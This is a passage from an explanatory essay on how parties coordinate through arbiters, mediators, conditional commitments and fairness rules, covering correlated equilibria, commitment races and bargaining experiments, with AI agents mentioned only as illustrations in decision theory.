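Players could also commit to following the arbiter before they hear the advice. Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial studied this variant in 1978, and Peyton Young later called the result a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Committing in advance requires less of the players, since nobody can back out after hearing advice they dislike. But if one player refuses to commit, the others still follow their advice, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player who refuses gets 3 by defecting against someone who was advised to cooperate.

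Ngo's promise is stronger because the other party reacts to a refusal. Duffy and Feltovich calculate that in a game of Chicken, advice alone can give each player at most 6 3/7 if it treats them equally. Committing in advance doesn't raise that figure in this game. If each player instead defers to Z only if the other does, and otherwise refuses to yield, Z can tell both to yield every time. Each then gets 7, and anyone who refuses to defer gets at most 3.

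### An arbiter that acts for the parties

An arbiter can also make the moves itself. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a *mediator* as a reliable entity that can ask players for the right to play on their behalf and then behaves in a way specified beforehand. The mediator cannot force players to accept, so any player can still play the game directly.

A mediator can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by announcing that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. The mediator replaces the players' own programs, but the payoffs are the same as for the same-text program, so it is an equilibrium for both players to delegate.

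In larger groups, an agreement also has to survive players who leave it together. Two of three firms might gain by dropping out as a pair even if neither would gain alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz call an agreement that no such coalition can profitably break a *strong mediated equilibrium*, and show that mediators can achieve it in a rich class of games. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study mediators with different information and show that one natural class of them makes fair and efficient outcomes stable against coalitions.

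Ngo's Z can be an adviser or a mediator, depending on what the parties can see. If Alice can read Bob's program and verify that it follows Z, her promise works like delegation and can support outcomes that advice alone can't. If she has only his word, Z is an adviser. Programs whose changes nobody can detect can sustain only the base game's own equilibria, as Duclaux and colleagues showed for equilibria in which nobody randomises.

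This limits the proposal in the cases it is meant for, which are long interactions with many small chances to cheat unnoticed. Bob will pass up those chances if he has bound himself to the surveyor's judgement, but if he has only said that he has, he can slope the driveway as he likes and claim that the surveyor would have approved. The prospect of losing Alice's cooperation later helps, but only against cheating that she eventually discovers.

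### Contracts that are agents

In the replies to Ngo, one participant described a Z that is more like a contract than a wise person. It is much smaller and easier to read than the parties, but it is also an agent that can make decisions. Another participant credited Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory on the same forum, with a similar idea in which agents defer to an "algorithm-contract".

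Suppose two companies share a warehouse. Each has a planning system too complicated for the other to inspect, so neither can verify that the other will keep its side of a bargain. But both can read a short program that assigns delivery slots. Each installs a copy and gives it control over that company's deliveries. The copies stay in contact and act as a single agent, rather than each coming to favor the company that installed it.

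The program can start with very little knowledge, because it can learn what each company wants as it goes, just as it learns about traffic. It could eventually become more capable than either company was when they set it up. Each company could also write its own version, as long as the two versions can recognise each other and cooperate, as two differently written FairBots do.

This design makes inspection easier, since a short program is easier to check than a company. But each side also has to verify that the other has handed over control of its deliveries, which means inspecting part of the other company. The program may also become unreadable after a few years of learning, so both sides would need to know from the start what it could turn into.

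One participant in the discussion doubted that such contracts solve the basic problem and thought they might only help agents who were already fairly nice to get started. The reply was that niceness is irrelevant, and that the real question is how agents with different values come to set up a contract together. Once they have one, an agent can maintain their coordination in situations that a fixed text would not cover. This is a fair defence of contracts as a way to keep an agreement going, but it leaves open how two parties who prefer different contracts end up building the same one.

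### An arbiter that works by being noticed

Some arbiters need neither a commitment nor control over anyone's moves. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* gives an example in which strangers with name tags sit in a circle and each writes down one name. If they all write the same name, the person named gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Otherwise they all get nothing. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves. Everyone can see the crown and knows that the others can see it, so they may well all write that player's name.

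The crown works only because everyone naming the same person is an equilibrium. If each player instead got $100 every time anyone wrote their name, they would all write their own, regardless of the crown. Similarly, a *focal arbitrator* can draw attention to one equilibrium, and people comply because they expect each other to, but the arbitrator can't make them act against their interest in the base game.

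Myerson also takes up the economist Kaushik Basu's question of why a passenger visiting a city for one day pays the taxi driver after getting out, when a pedestrian on the same street would refuse to pay him. Myerson imagines a $20 note on the ground between the driver and the other person. Either can claim it or walk away, and for every minute that both claim it, each loses $1.

In one equilibrium, the driver always claims the note and the other person leaves at once. In another, the roles are reversed. In a third, each person gives up with the same probability, about 4.8% every minute. The quarrel then lasts nearly ten minutes on average, and its cost cancels out the expected gain from the note, leaving each person with an expected net gain of zero. Myerson answers Basu that a shared sense of what is due leads the driver and passenger to one equilibrium and the driver and pedestrian to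 another, even though both pairs have the same options and payoffs.

A trusted bystander could settle the matter in the same way by saying whose money it is. The loser would get nothing, but they could expect nothing from the quarrel either. This makes the ruling much easier to accept than one in the pub game, where the friend who gives way can see exactly what the other has gained.

### Whether people follow advice

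Experimenters have tested advice and focal messages on people who were free to ignore them. In *Coordination via correlation*, the closest test to the coin in the pub game, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) had 214 students in Hong Kong play a similar game for 60 rounds. If both players chose X, one got 9 and the other 3. If both chose Y, the payoffs were reversed. If they chose differently, both got nothing.

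In some sessions, a computer announced X or Y to both players with equal probability before each round. In others, it announced @ or #, symbols that had no connection with the choices. The researchers never suggested that players use the announcements. The table shows how often players made matching choices.

| Announcement | Changing partners, all rounds | Changing partners, last ten rounds | Same partner, all rounds |
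|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 91% | 99% | 86% |
| @ or # | 58% | 67% | 92% |
| None | 55% | 60% | 87% |

When players changed partners, the plain announcement nearly eliminated failures, even though it left one player with a third of what the other got in every round. When players kept the same partner, announcements made no significant difference because many pairs took turns.

The plain announcement's success is surprising because small conflicts of interest undermined much stronger-looking cues in the experiments with discs and skyscrapers. Two differences may explain it. The computer favoured each player equally often, whereas a disc's position favoured one player in each game. Players in the announcement experiment also had 60 rounds of practice with feedback, while players with discs saw no results until the end. The experiments can't show which difference mattered more.

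In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) used a hawk-dove game to test whether a message can influence people simply by pointing to an outcome. Schelling had given the example of a bystander who directs traffic when the lights fail. He thought drivers tend to obey, even though the bystander has no authority and each driver would prefer to go first.

If one player insisted and the other yielded, the one who insisted got $2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, they got $1 each, and if both insisted, they lost $1 each. Before each round, the players received a message about which of them should insist. It came from a spinner, a participant chosen by lottery, or a participant who had done well in a quiz about a recent election. The researchers secretly told these participants what to recommend, so that all three sources gave the same messages.

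| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Participant chosen by lottery | 74% |
| Participant chosen by quiz score | 76% |

Even an obviously random spinner changed what people did. The quiz winners had a significantly stronger effect than the spinner, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two kinds of human leader differed. Players also rated their opponents as fairer when they followed the message, and as especially unfair when they insisted and the message did not support it.

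Before the spin, each player can expect $1 from following the spinner, compared with $0.50 from randomising. Afterwards, the player told to yield gets nothing if both obey. Yielding is still that player's best choice if the other is more likely than not to insist, because insisting too would risk the worst outcome. So a player who dislikes the result still has reason to obey it, as long as they are confident that the other player will act on the message.

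Duffy and Feltovich tested how far this obedience goes by varying the quality of the advice. Their 192 participants played the game of Chicken above for 40 rounds with changing partners and received private advice in half of the rounds. Each group knew the lottery that generated its advice.

| The lottery behind the advice | Payoff if all follow | Equilibrium? | Followed | Expected if players ignored it |
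|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's three outcomes, equally likely | 6.33 | Yes | 73% | 53% |
| A coin flip for who yields | 6.00 | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| One yields 80% of the time, otherwise both insist | 4.80 | Yes | 54% | 48% |
| Both yield 80% of the time, otherwise one does | 6.80 | No | 60% | 58% |

People mostly followed advice when it was in their interest and led to better results than they could expect without it. They largely ignored the advice that would have paid the most, presumably because anyone told to yield could gain by insisting. This suggests that they were not just trying to please the experimenters, and it counts against the idea that people will follow any arbiter with an attractive plan.

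The benefits were small, though. Players averaged 5.39 without advice, 5.44 with Aumann's lottery and 5.65 with the coin flip, and the differences between the kinds of advice were not statistically significant. Good results depend on both players in a pair following their advice, which happened only 53% of the time with Aumann's lottery.

People seem to reject advice in large part because they doubt the other player will follow it. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, gave players private advice in another hawk-dove game, and people were reluctant to follow some of it. They did follow it when they played against robots that always obeyed. They did so even when another person received the robot's earnings, so they were not simply happier to see a machine get the larger share.

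In that game, a player who insisted against one who yielded got 48 and the other got 9. If both yielded, they got 39 each, and if both insisted, 3 each. A player advised to yield faced a 40% chance that the other had the same advice, so yielding was worth 0.4 × 39 + 0.6 × 9 = 21, and insisting was worth 0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 3 = 21. Even a slight suspicion that the other player might yield despite advice to insist made insisting the better choice. Even so, people followed the advice about 80% of the time, according to Duffy and Feltovich.

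A conditional commitment is meant to remove this kind of doubt, since neither party has to follow Z unless the other is bound to do so. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an arbiter whose advice isn't binding than about the full arrangement Ngo describes.

### When the arbiter is misread, biased or mistaken

Alice and Bob may both defer to Z and still disagree about what Z would say, because each may honestly believe that a sensible arbiter would agree with them. Suppose Z would treat them equally, but with probability *m* they both read Z as favouring their own pub. In that case they sit apart and get 2 each. Otherwise they meet and average 15. Deferring is therefore worth 15(1 − *m*) + 2*m* = 15 − 13*m* on average. A refuser can get 10, so deferring is better only if *m* is below 5/13, or about 38%.

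The Hong Kong experiment with symbols shows how much it matters that players interpret a signal the same way. Both players saw the same symbol and knew they did, but those with changing partners did hardly better than players who got no announcement. Some groups worked out a common meaning, and one matched in all of the last ten rounds, but that took practice and feedback. Parties who can only imagine what Z would say may have no chance to practice or get feedback.

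The parties could choose a Z whose verdicts are easier to read. Nobody can misread a coin toss, and a short written rule leaves less room for argument than a wise person's judgement. But a coin toss gives no guidance on the slope of a driveway. The parties wanted Z because simple rules don't cover the cases they can't foresee, and the more judgement Z has to use, the more their predictions of it can diverge. Actually consulting Z would help a great deal, even if they could do so only on the questions where their predictions differ.

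Z can be biased and still meet the condition for deferring. If Z sends the friends to the Xavier with probability *x*, Alice expects 10 + 10*x* and Bob expects 20 − 10*x*. Neither figure can fall below 10, so the condition holds for every value of *x*. It holds even if Z always chooses the Xavier, though Bob is then indifferent between deferring and refusing. The condition keeps a party from accepting less than it could get by refusing, but it doesn't ensure that the gains are divided fairly.

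The need for consent gives parties some protection against biased human arbitrators. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (2020) points out that where no state enforces rulings, an arbitrator normally needs the parties to request the appointment and take part in the process, so the arrangement has to be worth accepting beforehand. An arbitrator who wants more work also has a reason to avoid a reputation for taking sides. Neither safeguard applies in the same way to an imagined Z, who has no business to lose. Bob can still protect himself by rejecting a biased Z before he commits, but he then risks having no arbiter.

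There is a more definite limit on how incompetent Z can be. Let *m* be the chance that Z mistakenly sends each friend alone to their own favourite. The arithmetic is then the same as for misreading, and the friends should tolerate mistakes on up to 38% of evenings. Ngo allows Z to be a group of people, who might catch one another's errors.

If Alice and Bob can each ignore Z's advice when they alone judge it clearly wrong, either can invoke that exception whenever the advice goes against them. They could instead require both signatures to set the advice aside. They would then correct mistakes that hurt them both, such as being sent to different pubs, but advice that hurts only Bob would stand.

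## How an arbiter is chosen, and the race to commit first

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a third party should pick their pub each week, and each has a candidate. Alice's would send them to the Xavier 80% of the time, and Bob's would send them to the Yggdrasil 80% of the time. If they defer to different people, neither promise takes effect and each goes to their own favourite. Their average payoffs are:

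| | Bob defers to Alice's candidate | Bob defers to his own |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice defers to her own candidate** | 18, 12 | 2, 2 |
| **Alice defers to Bob's** | 2, 2 | 12, 18 |

This is the pub game with arbiters in place of pubs. The friends have less to quarrel about, since the one who gives way gets 12 instead of 10. But if they have no basis for choosing the same arbiter and randomise as before, each backs their own candidate with probability 8/13. They then agree only 47% of the time and average about 8.2, hardly more than the 7.3 they averaged without arbiters.

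A fair coin favours neither friend, but the neighbours with the driveway need an arbiter with judgement. Anyone who knows enough about driveways to judge probably has views on gravel and asphalt, and those views will suit one neighbour better than the other.

### Ways to settle on an arbiter

Parties who can talk can negotiate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a commitment *multilateral* if it takes effect only once several parties consent, as a legal contract does. The neighbours can discuss names without risk, but either can hold out for their favourite. Judging by Fearon's model of treaties, bargaining over arbiters may still be quicker than bargaining over outcomes. With his treaties at 0.6 and 0.4 and the same costs, halving the distance between the two options cuts the expected wait by slightly more than half.

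A shared history can make one candidate obvious. Ngo's example is two people of the same religion, who could both follow what its central figure would have advised. If they can barely communicate, he would accept a worse arbiter if it were more obvious. For people of different religions, he suggests the compromise that the two central figures would have reached. That helps only if both sides imagine the same compromise, and each has reason to imagine one that favours its own side.

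The two friends could also form a council, giving each candidate half the decisions. They would then go to each pub equally often and average 15. Bob could do better by nominating someone who always picks the Yggdrasil, which would give him 16 and Alice 14. Alice could respond by nominating someone who always picks the Xavier, returning both averages to 15. The exaggerated nominations cancel out here, but two extremists might never agree on a decision they have to make together, such as one about a driveway.

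The friends would also need to decide how to count votes. Suppose Alice's tradition has two revered figures who favour the Xavier, and Bob's has one who favours the Yggdrasil. The friends would go to the Xavier two times in three if each figure had one vote, but half the time if each tradition had one vote.

### Choosing as if one didn't know who one was

Each party could also ask what it would have wanted before learning which party it was. Political philosophers call this reasoning behind a *veil of ignorance*. Ngo connects it with *updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation.

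*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) illustrates the theory with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict you would have paid on heads. Paying gains you nothing once you have seen heads, but before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads.

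Suppose Alice and Bob each reason as if they had an even chance of being either friend. Meeting at either the Xavier or the Yggdrasil is then worth (20 + 10)/2 = 15. They would choose to meet, but the veil gives them no reason to prefer one pub over the other.

The veil of ignorance can produce a definite answer when the payoffs are less symmetric, but only if the parties agree on how to compare them. Payoffs in game theory represent how a player ranks options and gambles, so multiplying all of Bob's by ten doesn't change his preferences. But it does change the values behind the veil, where the Xavier would be worth (20 + 100)/2 = 60 and the Yggdrasil (10 + 200)/2 = 105. Someone has to decide how many of Alice's points equal one of Bob's, and Alice and Bob would each gain from a different answer.

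They also have to agree on what to forget. This is easiest for two branches of the same agent, such as two copies of a program that have received different data. Ngo suggests that the branches defer to their last common ancestor, the program as it was before the split. Alice and Bob have no such ancestor. Suppose 80% of people in their town share Alice's tastes and the rest share Bob's. If the friends forget only which of the two they are, the pubs tie and they can flip a coin. If they imagine that they could be anyone in town, the Xavier is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 and the Yggdrasil only 12. Alice would rather forget more and Bob less, so choosing how much to forget is another version of the pub game.

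Ngo proposes forgetting things in several different orders and letting a council combine the results. The parties then need a rule for combining them. Even if they forget the same facts, they may have started with different beliefs, which Soto points out can lead updateless agents to choose incompatible policies.

### Commitment races

A party that expects a long argument over arbiters may try to avoid it by committing first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) described a *commitment race*, in which each party tries to commit before the others so that they must adapt to it.

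Kokotajlo had in mind agents that care only about the expected consequences of their choices, not about how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for it, even if the other party made the threat to exploit this tendency. It also makes threats whenever it expects them to work. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, the first to commit can gain a great deal.

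The standard example of a race to commit first is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and either can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing out their steering wheel.

Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken with the payoffs used earlier. They will meet tomorrow and can then sign a conditional agreement to yield, worth 7 to each. Today, each can bind themselves to insist without seeing what the other does. If only one of them does so, the other finds out tomorrow and yields.

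| | Bob binds himself today | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice binds herself today** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Alice waits** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken itself, so the prospect of a good agreement tomorrow only makes Alice and Bob play Chicken today instead. Alice gains by binding herself if she thinks Bob is less than 40% likely to do the same. If she puts the chance at 30%, she expects 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 from binding and 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.8 from waiting. If Bob believes the same about her, both bind themselves today and crash tomorrow.

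An agent can effectively commit first even if it acts later. If Bob predicts on Monday what Alice will commit to on Friday, and adapts to it, she has in effect moved first. Learning about the other party can therefore weaken one's position, which puts pressure on each side to commit while it knows little. In Kokotajlo's second example, two AI systems bind themselves early to punish bullies. They use different formulas for a fair split, so each later sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. He thinks software may be especially prone to such mistakes because it could bind itself by changing its own code, but he doesn't claim that disaster is likely.

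The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't lead to this kind of race. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unconditional promise by one player leads to mutual cooperation in that game. If Alice commits to cooperating, Bob defects. Committing first helps when the other party's best reply is to give way, as in Chicken and the pub game.

### Whether symmetric commitments end the race

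Ngo argues that races arise because each party commits separately, and that symmetric commitments avoid them. If each party promises to follow Z provided the other does too, both are bound by the same terms and neither gains by signing first. In Chicken, a symmetric promise to yield gives each player a payoff of 7, whoever signs first.

A commenter on the thread objects that this assumes the problem is already solved, because the parties can race over whether to make only symmetric commitments. Bob might commit to insisting before Alice can offer him the symmetric promise.

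Whether Bob gains by refusing to sign depends on Alice's fallback, which is what she does if he refuses. If she yields, he gets 9 by refusing, so both players race to commit first. If she insists, he gets 7 by signing and nothing by refusing. Both players can safely rush to adopt a promise that falls back on insisting, because they get 7 each if both adopt it. So symmetric commitments can work against a rival who would otherwise insist, but the fallback has to be firm, and Bob has to know about it before he binds himself, or they crash.

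A promise can also favour one side even when its terms are symmetric. Suppose Alice promises first that she will follow her own candidate for arbiter if Bob does too, and will otherwise go to the Xavier. Bob gets 12 by joining her and at most 10 by refusing, so he joins and she gets 18. Bob would gain just as much by committing first to his own candidate, but if both commit at once, each gets 2. The reply is right about this case. Symmetric promises end the race only if the parties already have one obvious arbiter.

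Another answer is never to reward anyone for committing first. Derek Parfit worked through a version of this in 1984, imagining people whose dispositions are visible to everyone, including one who always carries out threats. That person could demand the largest share of any joint gain, or even enslave others by threatening to destroy everyone. Parfit's remedy was to become someone who visibly ignores threats, because the threatener would gain nothing by threatening such a person.

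Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a related decision theory, made a similar argument in reply to Kokotajlo. If Alice responds to greedy demands in a way that leaves Bob no better off than a fair demand would, Bob gains nothing by committing to a greedy demand, however early he does it. This goes further than Ngo's proposal because it doesn't require a symmetric promise from Bob.

Whether ignoring threats protects Alice still depends on what Bob knows. In Parfit's story, a threatener forgets that his victim now ignores threats, and he threatens to set off a bomb unless he is given a coconut. The victim refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit concluded that it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but that the refusal was irrational. Whether or not he was right, the policy deters threats only from people who know about it, and Bob may have bound himself earlier, when he had good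 reason to expect Alice to yield.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as greedy. If each considers the other's demand greedy and refuses to yield, neither gives way. Dai wrote that he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one particular game into a general decision theory. Kokotajlo expected truly rational agents to handle such situations well but was less confident about the AI systems people will actually build.

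Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that updateless agents must avoid learning about each other. He argued that such an agent can learn anything because it responds to information as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the agent still has to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns. If Alice yields whenever she learns that Bob has bound himself, she avoids crashes but lets him control her. Ignoring his commitment prevents that control, but they may crash. Soto argued that the better choice depends on her initial beliefs about Bob, and that agents with different beliefs may choose badly matched policies.

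He also doubts that greater intelligence would automatically solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating copies of itself. More intelligent parties can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves.

### Commitments made over several rounds

*Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) models two players who can gradually give up some of their actions before a game begins. In each round, a player can wait, rule out actions for a small payoff penalty, or permanently give up the right to rule out more. Once no player who can still rule out actions chooses to, they play the game with the actions that remain.

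In one version of the Stag Hunt, two stag hunters get 100 each and two hare hunters get 80 each. A lone stag hunter gets 20 and a lone hare hunter gets 90. If Alice expects them both to hunt hare, she can give up the option of hunting hare. Bob then does better to hunt stag, and she gets 100 minus the small amount she loses by committing, instead of 80. So hunting hare together can't be the final result. In equilibrium neither has to give anything up, because being able to do so is enough to rule out that result.

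The right to renounce later commitments matters when there are more outcomes. Dutta and Ishii give an example with four possible meeting points, called A to D here:

| Meeting point | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

Without that right, the players can get stuck. Both rule out A and B in the first round and then meet at C. Alice gains nothing by waiting, because she would have to rule out the same places in the next round to keep them from ending up at D.

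If Alice can renounce further commitments, the threat of D disappears, because Bob is then the only one who can still commit, and he would rather pay the small cost of binding himself to C than end up at D. Alice gets C without paying to commit, so the original plan is no longer an equilibrium. Dutta and Ishii prove that in games like this, where the players rank all the outcomes in the same order, only the best outcome remains an equilibrium outcome, so each player's ability to renounce further commitments helps both.

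The proof doesn't cover the pub game, where the friends disagree about which outcome is best. Under the same rules, Alice can bind herself to the Xavier while Bob stays free, or Bob can bind himself to the Yggdrasil while Alice stays free. Both are equilibria. The friends never bind themselves to different pubs in equilibrium, but a race is dangerous when the parties don't know who will commit first, and this result doesn't cover that case. An equilibrium assumes that each friend correctly expects who will commit, and Dutta and Ishii exclude random choices during the commitment rounds.

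Letting players take back hasty commitments may not help either. A follow-up project, summarised in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, studied commitments that players can revoke. In a coordination game with four actions per player, a bad equilibrium returned even though both committing and revoking were costly.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies two players with conflicting interests who divide a new prize in every period. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half. If their demands are incompatible, they lose that period's prize. If both stay flexible, they divide it according to a *status quo*.

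When past deals don't affect the status quo, players who commit demand everything. Suppose the status quo is an even split, each player's payoff equals their share, and Alice considers committing to 70%. She could instead demand everything with probability 0.7 and stay flexible otherwise. If Bob is flexible, this gives her an average of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 instead of 0.7, and she incurs the commitment cost less often. Demanding 70% is no safer, because any demand above half clashes with Bob's if he also commits.

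The result changes if each successful division becomes the status quo for the next period. There are then equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs both demand exactly half in almost every period. Giving in once would set a bad precedent, so each has more reason to resist an extreme demand, even at the risk of losing a prize. Pei shows that players can sustain this equal split without threatening to waste large amounts later. But he proves only that such equilibria exist, not that players will find them, and precedent works only in a long relationship.

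### Parties who can barely communicate

In tacit bargaining experiments, people who can't communicate often coordinate poorly when their interests conflict. But those players couldn't choose an arbiter or bind themselves in advance. The literature on parties who must do both is mostly theoretical.

Agents can race to commit first even without contact, because a commitment can influence someone who works out that it exists without being told. A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because its wearer has decided to act on prior beliefs alone. If both drivers wear one, they are playing ordinary Chicken. When they randomise, as in the earlier calculation, each insists 40% of the time, so they crash 16%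 of the time.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) similarly proposed that a superintelligent AI avoid simulating the other party until it has made its own commitment. The author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. What remained was the more modest claim that a suitable commitment could stop a small overlap between two parties' demands from turning into a disaster.

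Another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post suggested committing early to a procedure instead of a demand. When the parties met, they would first agree on the facts, using the best information available by then, and then apply a rule for dividing the gains. This would protect them from acting on outdated beliefs. They would still need to have chosen compatible rules, possibly before either knew the other existed.

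## Agreeing when the parties have different ideas of fairness

Alice and Bob can rent a kiln for 100 hours a month, but only if they first agree how to divide the time. Alice could use all 100 hours, while Bob could use at most 50. Bob thinks they should split the time equally, so he commits to taking 50 hours. Alice thinks she should get twice as much as Bob because she can use twice as many hours, so she commits to taking 66⅔. Their claims add up to 116⅔ hours, so they lose the kiln.

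Each claim follows from a standard theory of bargaining. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the division with the largest product of their gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. If Alice and Bob each value every hour they can use equally, the product is largest at 50 hours each. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could gain. Alice could gain 100 hours and Bob 50, so each gets two thirds of that maximum, which is 66⅔ hours for Alice and 33⅓ for Bob.

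| Rule | Alice's hours | Bob's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of gains | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky: same fraction of the best possible gain | 66⅔ | 33⅓ |
| Same gain in money, if an hour is worth three times as much to Bob | 75 | 25 |

Bob's 50-hour limit doesn't change the result under Nash's rule, because an equal split is possible with or without it. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the limit lowers what Bob could hope for and therefore what he gets. People can reasonably disagree about which rule is right. Equality was a strong focal point in Schelling's $100 puzzle because there was only one obvious way to measure it. Here there are at least three, so Alice can't work out what Bob will expect just by resolving to be fair.

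### Unfair deals that cost both sides

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes a rule for parties who honestly disagree about fairness. Its example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs from the table used so far. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The players can read each other's programs, so they can make binding agreements.

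| Over four rounds | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 8 | 8 |
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| Alice always cooperates, Bob defects once | 9 | 14 |

Alice considers (12, 12) fair. The last deal in the table is still better for her than mutual defection, but her program should refuse it. If her program accepts that deal and Bob has read the program, he will never offer her anything better.

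Now suppose Bob sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. (The four rounds can't produce exactly this result, since Bob can average at most about 12.7 when Alice averages 11, but the figures are only illustrative.) If Alice accepts, Bob gets 13 instead of 12 because of his view of fairness, which gives others a reason to adopt the same view. If she insists on (12, 12) and he insists on (11, 13), they each get 8.

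Yudkowsky's rule lets Alice accept a deal she considers unfair, but only if Bob also gets less than he would at the point she considers fair. A deal worth 10 to Alice and 11 to Bob qualifies because Bob would get 12 at that point. Bob can also accept it if he follows the same rule, because Alice gets 10 instead of the 11 he thinks she deserves. Both get more than 8, though each thinks the other has been unreasonable.

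To find such a deal, each party can prepare a list that starts with its fair point and gets steadily worse for both sides. Yudkowsky gives the example of a list that begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Suppose this is Alice's list for dividing 200 points, with her payoff written first, and Bob thinks he should get 110. His list, in the same order, begins (90, 110), (89, 108), (88, 106). The best deal on both lists is (80, 90). Bob would have got 100 by accepting Alice's view, so he loses 10 points by claiming 110. With these lists, every extra point he claims reduces his payoff by one point and Alice's by two, so he has no reason to claim more than he believes is fair.

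Even when the disagreement is honest, this protection makes Alice and Bob lose 30 of their 200 points, and they can't safely agree to recover them afterwards. If they shared the 30 points equally, they would end up at (95, 105), and Bob would have gained 5 points by claiming too much.

#### How large the penalty should be

A reader named Stuart suggested a less wasteful method, in which each party gets what the other thinks that party deserves. Alice would then get 90 and Bob 100, which is better for both than (80, 90). Bob neither gains nor loses by overstating his claim. Another reader pointed out that Bob could therefore hurt Alice without hurting himself, whether from spite or to carry out a threat. Even a tiny penalty for overstating would deter someone who is merely indifferent.

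Yudkowsky replied that the penalty also has to be large enough to deter overstating when some people give in. Suppose Bob loses *k* points for every point Alice loses as she moves down her list, and Alice loses *k* points for every point Bob loses as he moves down his. If Bob claims *d* points too many, he ends up *kd*/(1 − *k*) below 100 and she ends up *d*/(1 − *k*) below it. But if he meets someone who accepts whatever he calls fair, he gains *d*. He therefore gains on average from overstating whenever the share of such people is above *k*.

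| Penalty *k* | Result when Bob claims 110 | Points lost | Overstating pays if more than this share give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Stuart's method) | 90, 100 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 88.9, 98.9 | 12.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 80, 90 | 30 | 50% |

A lenient penalty suits people who trust each other to be honest, while a harsher one is safer among strangers.

The penalty also has to leave Bob worse off given his other opportunities. Suppose a shop thinks a customer is insisting on an unfairly low price for paperclips, so it sells the customer only half as many as they want. If the customer can buy the other half next door at the same price, they have lost nothing.

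Yudkowsky takes each party's idea of fairness as given. His rule limits the damage from a disagreement like the one about the kiln, but it doesn't settle who is right.

### A formal version

*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, generalises the rule to any number of players. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains every outcome in which that player doesn't feel exploited, even if they are exploiting someone else. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

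This would fail if the fair sets had nothing in common, so the post restricts what players may consider fair. Whatever the others do, each player must have at least one response that wouldn't leave that player feeling exploited. If two responses are acceptable, so is any mixture of them, and the acceptable responses can't change abruptly when the others change their behaviour slightly. Under these conditions, a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that the fair sets overlap.

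One of the post's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player thinks they should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the standard payoffs used here, Alice thinks she should get 2.1 and Bob 1.8, and Bob thinks the reverse. For every point that a player falls short of 2.1, they insist that the other get 0.1 less than 1.8. The best outcome in both fair sets gives each player the same payoff *x*, where

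*x* = 1.8 − 0.1(2.1 − *x*), so *x* ≈ 1.77.

Both therefore cooperate about 77% of the time. If both always cooperated, each would get 2, which is more than the other considers acceptable.

The method can also fail to determine a single outcome. Suppose Bob thinks any outcome is fair as long as he cooperates, and Alice objects only if he gets more than she does. Every outcome from (2, 2) to (3, 0) is then in both fair sets, and none of them is better for both players than another. The method has to pick one arbitrarily, and it doesn't protect Bob from exploitation he doesn't recognise.

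### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Lists of worse and worse deals don't help when one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose Bob proposes how to split $10, and Alice can only accept or leave them both with nothing. She thinks $5 each is fair, but he offers her $4. If she always accepts such offers, he has no reason to offer more, but if she always refuses them, she gets nothing even when he has made an honest mistake.

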